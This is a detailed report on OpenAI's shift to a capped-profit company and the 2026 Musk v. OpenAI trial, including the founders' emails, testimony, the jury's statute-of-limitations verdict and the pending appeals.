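In January 2018 OpenAI considered an initial coin offering, in which it would sell a new digital currency to the public. OpenAI says the sale would have raised $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary and that Musk at first agreed to it. The surviving emails from that month show that he knew of the idea, but not that he endorsed it. On 31 January he wrote that he would not support it because OpenAI would lose its credibility.

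In the same email, Musk said OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". In its December 2024 timeline, OpenAI paraphrased this as certain failure "unless we merged into Tesla", but Musk's email did not include that condition. He saw two options, greatly expanding OpenAI with much larger donations or greatly expanding Tesla's AI work, and suggested that perhaps both could happen. The next morning he clearly favored Tesla, endorsing Karpathy's proposal to make it OpenAI's "cash cow".

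Brockman answered the first email that night. He wrote that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground" and that to keep it they must "try our best to remain a non-profit". This is awkward for OpenAI, since less than three months earlier he had concluded that he truly wanted a B-corp. However, he promised only to try, and he was open about the alternative. In the same email, he told Musk that potential backers had an appetite for donations but a "very large appetite" for investments, and that Altman was working on a new way to raise money.

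Musk announced his departure to the staff on 20 February. Joshua Achiam, who had joined OpenAI as an intern the previous September, according to Local News Matters, described the meeting at the trial. He said 50 to 60 employees attended and Musk told them he had a conflict of interest because Tesla would soon compete with OpenAI for engineers. Musk seemed determined to pursue AGI fast, before someone else could build and misuse it. Achiam said that when he called this reckless, Musk "snapped and called me a jackass", The American Bazaar reported. Achiam is not a neutral witness, since he is now OpenAI's chief futurist and owns a stake in it worth more than $10 million.

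According to OpenAI, Musk also told the staff to pursue the path they saw to raising billions a year. He agreed to keep donating and advising.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began planning a new for-profit within weeks of Musk's exit. In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about a "new commercial venture". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

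Musk, at least, heard about part of the plan on 25 March, when Zilis told him that Altman was considering letting large companies invest, with returns capped at 50 times their money. In April she added that this would involve an unusual subsidiary. Altman sent Musk draft terms on 31 August, and Musk did not reply.

On 26 December Musk wrote that OpenAI's chance of staying relevant without a dramatic change was "0%. Not 1%." It needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI cites this line in both posts as evidence that he recognised the need for a for-profit. He did not mention a for-profit, though it is hard to see how he thought a charity could raise that much.

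On 6 March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of OpenAI LP, the capped-profit company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board would control the company. Altman told Musk that investors understood they "should never expect a profit". Five days later, after the news broke, Musk asked Altman to "be explicit that I have no financial interest" in the for-profit arm, but he did not object to its existence. OpenAI says it offered Musk equity several times and he declined.

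Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman gave Musk the details of the cap on investors' returns or told him about the nonprofit's transfer of assets and staff to the new company. Returns would have to pass $250 billion before the nonprofit received its share, and the transfer included substantially all its intellectual property and all its employees. The draft did, however, mention the 100-times limit and that the company now employed most of the staff.

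Musk's objection to a for-profit OpenAI depended on the terms. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt reminded him of earlier testimony that capped profits would not break the agreement to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Musk answered that it depended on how high the cap was (Fortune, 2026).

### Who "we" were

Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever exchanged the released messages about a for-profit, often through Zilis. Zaremba and Schulman are not on any of the negotiation threads. OpenAI blacked out some recipients, but the court's copy of "Honest Thoughts" shows that one of them was Sam Teller, an aide to Musk. He may well be the hidden recipient in other threads. As far as the emails show, only three of the five people who signed "we and Elon decided" took part in the decision.

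Zaremba probably knew about the talks as they happened. Zilis wrote on 22 September 2017 that Altman disliked how much Brockman and Sutskever kept "the whole team in the loop". She added that almost everyone had by then heard that the for-profit was not happening. In January 2018 Altman told Musk that he planned to consult the whole team confidentially about the ICO. Zaremba may also have attended Musk's farewell, since 50 to 60 people came and OpenAI had only 55 staff the previous July. None of these messages shows what Zaremba thought of a for-profit or of Musk's terms.

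## What did the 2026 trial decide about the founding mission?

On 18 May 2026, the jury in Musk's federal case decided only that he had sued too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission, or even whether Musk's gifts came with conditions. However, Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever testified under oath about the founding, and a pretrial order set out what a donor in Musk's position would have to prove.

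### From the state suit to the federal trial

Musk withdrew his state lawsuit in June 2024 and filed the federal one on 5 August. It began with 26 claims, according to a court filing of 10 April by OpenAI (2026), and most never reached a jury. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed some, including three that Musk had brought on the nonprofit's behalf without legal standing to do so, and postponed others to a second phase. In October 2025, under her order to narrow the case, Musk gave up his claim that OpenAI had broken an implied contract and kept one for unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense. He was therefore no longer asking a jury to enforce the "Founding Agreement" of his first complaint.

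On 15 January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case without a trial. At that stage a judge reads the evidence in the light most favourable to the side resisting the request and decides only whether there is a real dispute to try, so her refusal was not a finding that Musk was right.

The most important part of her order concerned breach of charitable trust, the claim that OpenAI diverted assets given for a charitable purpose to other uses. A gift creates a charitable trust if the donor makes it for a specific charitable purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general use. OpenAI said Musk's gifts were for general use. Musk said he had attached two terms, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers held that such terms could create a trust even though they matched what OpenAI already said about itself. Whether Musk had attached them was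 a question for the trial. She described openness as one of OpenAI's founding principles, but left out the words "when applicable" when she quoted the certificate of incorporation on this point.

The order sent four claims against OpenAI to trial: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud (a breach of a duty of trust that misleads someone). It also kept a claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach. Musk dropped both fraud claims just before the trial opened on 27 April. Brockman's journal mattered most to those claims, because Musk would have had to prove that Brockman and Altman deceived him when they said they would keep the nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers had written that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". Without the fraud claims, the jury no longer had to decide whether Brockman had intended to deceive Musk.

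### What Musk asked for

In his 2024 state complaint, Musk said any damages would go to charity, but in January 2026, according to OpenAI, he asked for more than $100 billion for himself, to come from the nonprofit. His expert, Paul Wazzan, multiplied the value of OpenAI's for-profit business by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk's contributions. During the trial, the defence valued the nonprofit's stake at roughly $200 billion. At that valuation, Musk's January request would have taken about half the wealth of the charity he said he was defending, or more.

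On 7 April, less than three weeks before the trial, he asked for the money to go to the nonprofit instead. Press reports put the sum at $134 billion or $150 billion. He also asked the court to:

- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and remove both Altman and Brockman as officers;
- order OpenAI to honour its "original charter commitments", with the court able to police future products, fundraising and deals;
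- undo the restructuring of October 2025.

Musk's lawyer Toberoff said that returning the money to the charity had always been the essence of the case. The first complaint supports him, but the January request does not. OpenAI called the change an ambush. It pointed out that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had approved the 2025 restructuring and that Musk had not tried to block the final version. Musk's own nonprofit expert, David Schizer, had testified that he was concerned with "earlier" restructurings. That testimony also drew attention to how long ago the disputed events had happened.

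### Two accounts of the founding promise

Musk testified first. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), he said he had helped found a nonprofit as a "counterpoint" to DeepMind, which he saw as profit-driven and closed-source. He said he had given to a charity and would accept a for-profit arm only if it stayed small. In an earlier deposition, he said he had agreed to keep funding OpenAI after the 2017 talks because he understood that "the fundamental mission of being a nonprofit open-source company continued".

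Musk's lawyers used an exchange from October 2015 to argue that he had attached conditions to his gifts. Altman asked him for $30 million over five years, and Musk replied that governance was "critical" because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. His reply is a condition of sorts, but it is vague and doesn't mention nonprofit status or open source.

An email from November 2015 is more specific. It proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3" (a tax-exempt charity) with a "crystal clear focus" on spreading the benefits of advanced AI widely. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) attributes the email to Musk, and is probably right, since it places the proposal in the same message as his suggestion of the name "Freemind". If so, the email is good evidence of what Musk wanted but weaker evidence of what anyone promised him. Law360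 attributes it to Altman, which would make it close to a promise.

Altman and OpenAI said no one had ever promised that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit forever. They said the nonprofit could not raise the money it needed, and that Musk sued because he had failed to get control. Altman testified that the founders did not think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions. He also said he felt Musk "had abandoned us" and had not kept his promises, OPB reported.

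Sutskever supported the part about money. He testified that progress in AI requires a very large computer, and that the question of how to get one was "the genesis of the for-profit conversations" (quoted in The Ringer, 2026). His testimony on this point carries more weight than Altman's because he had worried in 2017 about both Musk's and Altman's motives.

Two exhibits are particularly awkward for Musk. In December 2016 he told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that setting up OpenAI as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". In September 2017 he texted Zilis and others that they should get going on the OpenAI B-corp, "as I promised Greg and Ilya". These messages are hard to reconcile with a firm understanding in 2015 that ruled out any for-profit company. They are more consistent with his statement at the trial that a for-profit could exist if it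 stayed small. They don't settle what Altman and Brockman promised him later in September 2017, after the talks collapsed.

Musk's lawyers argued that the for-profit had not stayed small, and that moving OpenAI's technology and staff into it while Microsoft invested $13 billion had stripped the nonprofit of meaningful resources. Brockman disclosed that his stake was worth about $30 billion, 30 times the sum he had asked himself about in his journal. Altman held more than $1.65 billion in companies, including Helion Energy and Cerebras, that later made large deals with OpenAI. The defence answered that the nonprofit had become one of the best funded in the world. The two sides' claims could both be true if the nonprofit grew rich from a company that no longer served its purpose.

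The jury heard much less about safety, the part of the mission Zaremba has written about most. Each side accused the other of caring too little about it, but Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped them from offering evidence. She also refused to let the lawyers respond to jurors' questions on the subject. With the jury out of the room, she called the trial "a gigantic irony", because Musk was warning about a for-profit OpenAI while building his own for-profit AI company.

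### How the jury reached its verdict

The nine jurors served in an advisory role, so their verdict guided the judge but did not bind her. They reached a unanimous verdict in less than two hours. Both sides had agreed to a verdict form that put the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing, first.

Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* describes how the jurors completed the verdict form. They first found that Musk had missed the deadline for his claim of breach of charitable trust, so they skipped the question of whether anyone was liable for it. They then found that his unjust enrichment claim was also too late. Because both claims were out of time, the instructions required them to skip the rest of the form, including the claim against Microsoft.

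Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and dismissed all three claims from the bench. Michigan Public (2026) reported that she said she had always intended to accept it and that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. Her May ruling doesn't contradict her January order, because in January she had not yet heard the witnesses and had to give Musk the benefit of the doubt on when he knew.

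### Working out the deadline

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. Counting back from 5 August 2024 gives cut-off dates of 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022. The clock does not necessarily start when the harm is done. Under California's "discovery rule", it can start later, when the person suing learns of the wrong or has reason to. The dispute was therefore largely about what Musk knew, and when:

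| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk begins to suspect he is being "swindled", by his own testimony |
| August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for the capped-profit company |
| March 2019 | Altman sends him the draft announcement; Musk asks him to make clear that he has no financial interest |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
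| **5 August 2021** | **Cut-off for breach of charitable trust** |
| **5 August 2022** | **Cut-off for unjust enrichment** |
| Late 2022 to early 2023 | Musk says he realises what has happened, around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion deal |
| 5 August 2024 | Musk files the federal suit |

Musk said his suspicions grew in three phases, the last starting around 2022. If the jury had believed he had no good reason to know earlier, both claims would have been filed on time.

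OpenAI had published founding-era emails in 2024 to show that Musk agreed to a for-profit. Messages like these could also be used against him on timing, because they would make it hard for him to claim that he first heard of a for-profit in 2022.

But Musk could have known that OpenAI had a for-profit arm without knowing that OpenAI had broken a promise. If he would have accepted a small for-profit arm, the news of March 2019 gave him little to sue over. He argued that OpenAI changed gradually, that the cap on profits was "illusory", and that he wasn't told how much the nonprofit had handed over. This is a reasonable answer to the emails of 2018 and 2019, but a weaker one to his post of September 2020. In that post, he wrote that Microsoft's reported exclusive licence to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, seemed "like the opposite of open". He made much the same complaint about GPT-4 in his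 first lawsuit, more than three years later. Even if his state suit of February 2024 had paused the limitation period, the earlier cut-off would only have moved to February 2021, which is still after the post.

OpenAI also made an argument that relied less on the emails. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy said any charitable trust ended when Musk stopped donating in September 2020, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. A three-year period starting then would have run out in September 2023, almost 11 months before he sued.

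The verdict form does not show which of these arguments persuaded the jurors. FindLaw wrote that the jurors concluded Musk knew before 2021 that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit, but they only had to decide whether each claim was filed too late.

The case Musk argued at trial may have made it harder to show that he sued in time. All three breaches in his state complaint dated from 2023 or later. But at trial, his lawyers relied heavily on the movement of staff and technology out of the nonprofit, which began after OpenAI created the capped-profit company in 2019. A narrower case about GPT-4 and Microsoft's 2023 investment might have had a better chance of being considered timely, though OpenAI could still have pointed to the 2020 post.

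### What the court never decided

The jury did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI breached it, whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves unfairly, or what part Microsoft played. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim against Microsoft along with the others. The court also did not decide whether GPT-4 was AGI, although Musk had asked for that ruling in his first complaint.

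OpenAI's other defences also went undecided. One was laches, the argument that Musk's unreasonable delay had harmed the defendants. Another was "unclean hands", which stops a claimant from winning if he behaved badly in the same matter. OpenAI based this on Musk's efforts to hire its staff for a rival AI business, and there was some evidence for it. When Musk hired Karpathy for Tesla in June 2017, while still on OpenAI's board, he wrote that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me". That October he told a Neuralink co-founder that he could recruit directly from OpenAI.

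The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and wrote that the only question was "WHEN" Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. He is right that nobody ruled on the merits, which also means the trial did not establish a theft. Savitt, for OpenAI, had told the jury that deadlines have a practical purpose because people forget. He said his team had counted between 150 and 200 answers of "I don't recall" or "I don't remember" at the trial, nearly all from Musk's side.

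### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the appeal would be difficult, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact and Gonzalez Rogers suggested that when Musk knew enough to sue was a factual question. He would have a better chance if he could show a legal error, such as in the jury instructions, but The Ringer saw no sign of one.

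Musk's lawyers were still preparing the appeal on 26 May, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). It is unclear whether they have filed it since, or whether either side has asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to revisit the result. She had said she would follow her oral dismissal with a short written ruling. Musk may have to wait to appeal, because a federal appeal normally requires a final judgment on the whole case unless the judge enters a separate one on the dismissed claims. The second phase still included antitrust and false-advertising claims against OpenAI, as well as OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk.

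Musk's company xAI also sued OpenAI, in a separate case about trade secrets rather than the founding mission. A different judge, Rita Lin, dismissed that suit in June 2026, finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal secrets, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reported that xAI asked the Ninth Circuit that August to reverse her decision.

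### Zaremba in the trial record

The Ringer, OPB and Law360 do not name Zaremba as a witness, though more than 20 people testified. In her January order, Gonzalez Rogers named only Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever as OpenAI's founders. The lawsuit's filings include Brockman's 2016 email about Zaremba's offer from Facebook.

The Verge's summaries of the first batch of exhibits, released on 29 April 2026, do not name Zaremba either, but one exhibit may include him. It is a table of proposed shareholdings in the for-profit company, which Birchall sent to Musk in September 2017 and said came from Sutskever and Brockman. It gave Musk 51.20% and the other three 11.01% each, leaving almost 16% for everyone else. It also listed each initial employee by name or nickname with a proposed amount of equity, but The Verge does not reproduce the names. As one of the founding staff, Zaremba was probably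 on the list. That would mean his colleagues had proposed a share for him in the company they were negotiating with Musk, but it would not show that he had asked for one or knew about it.
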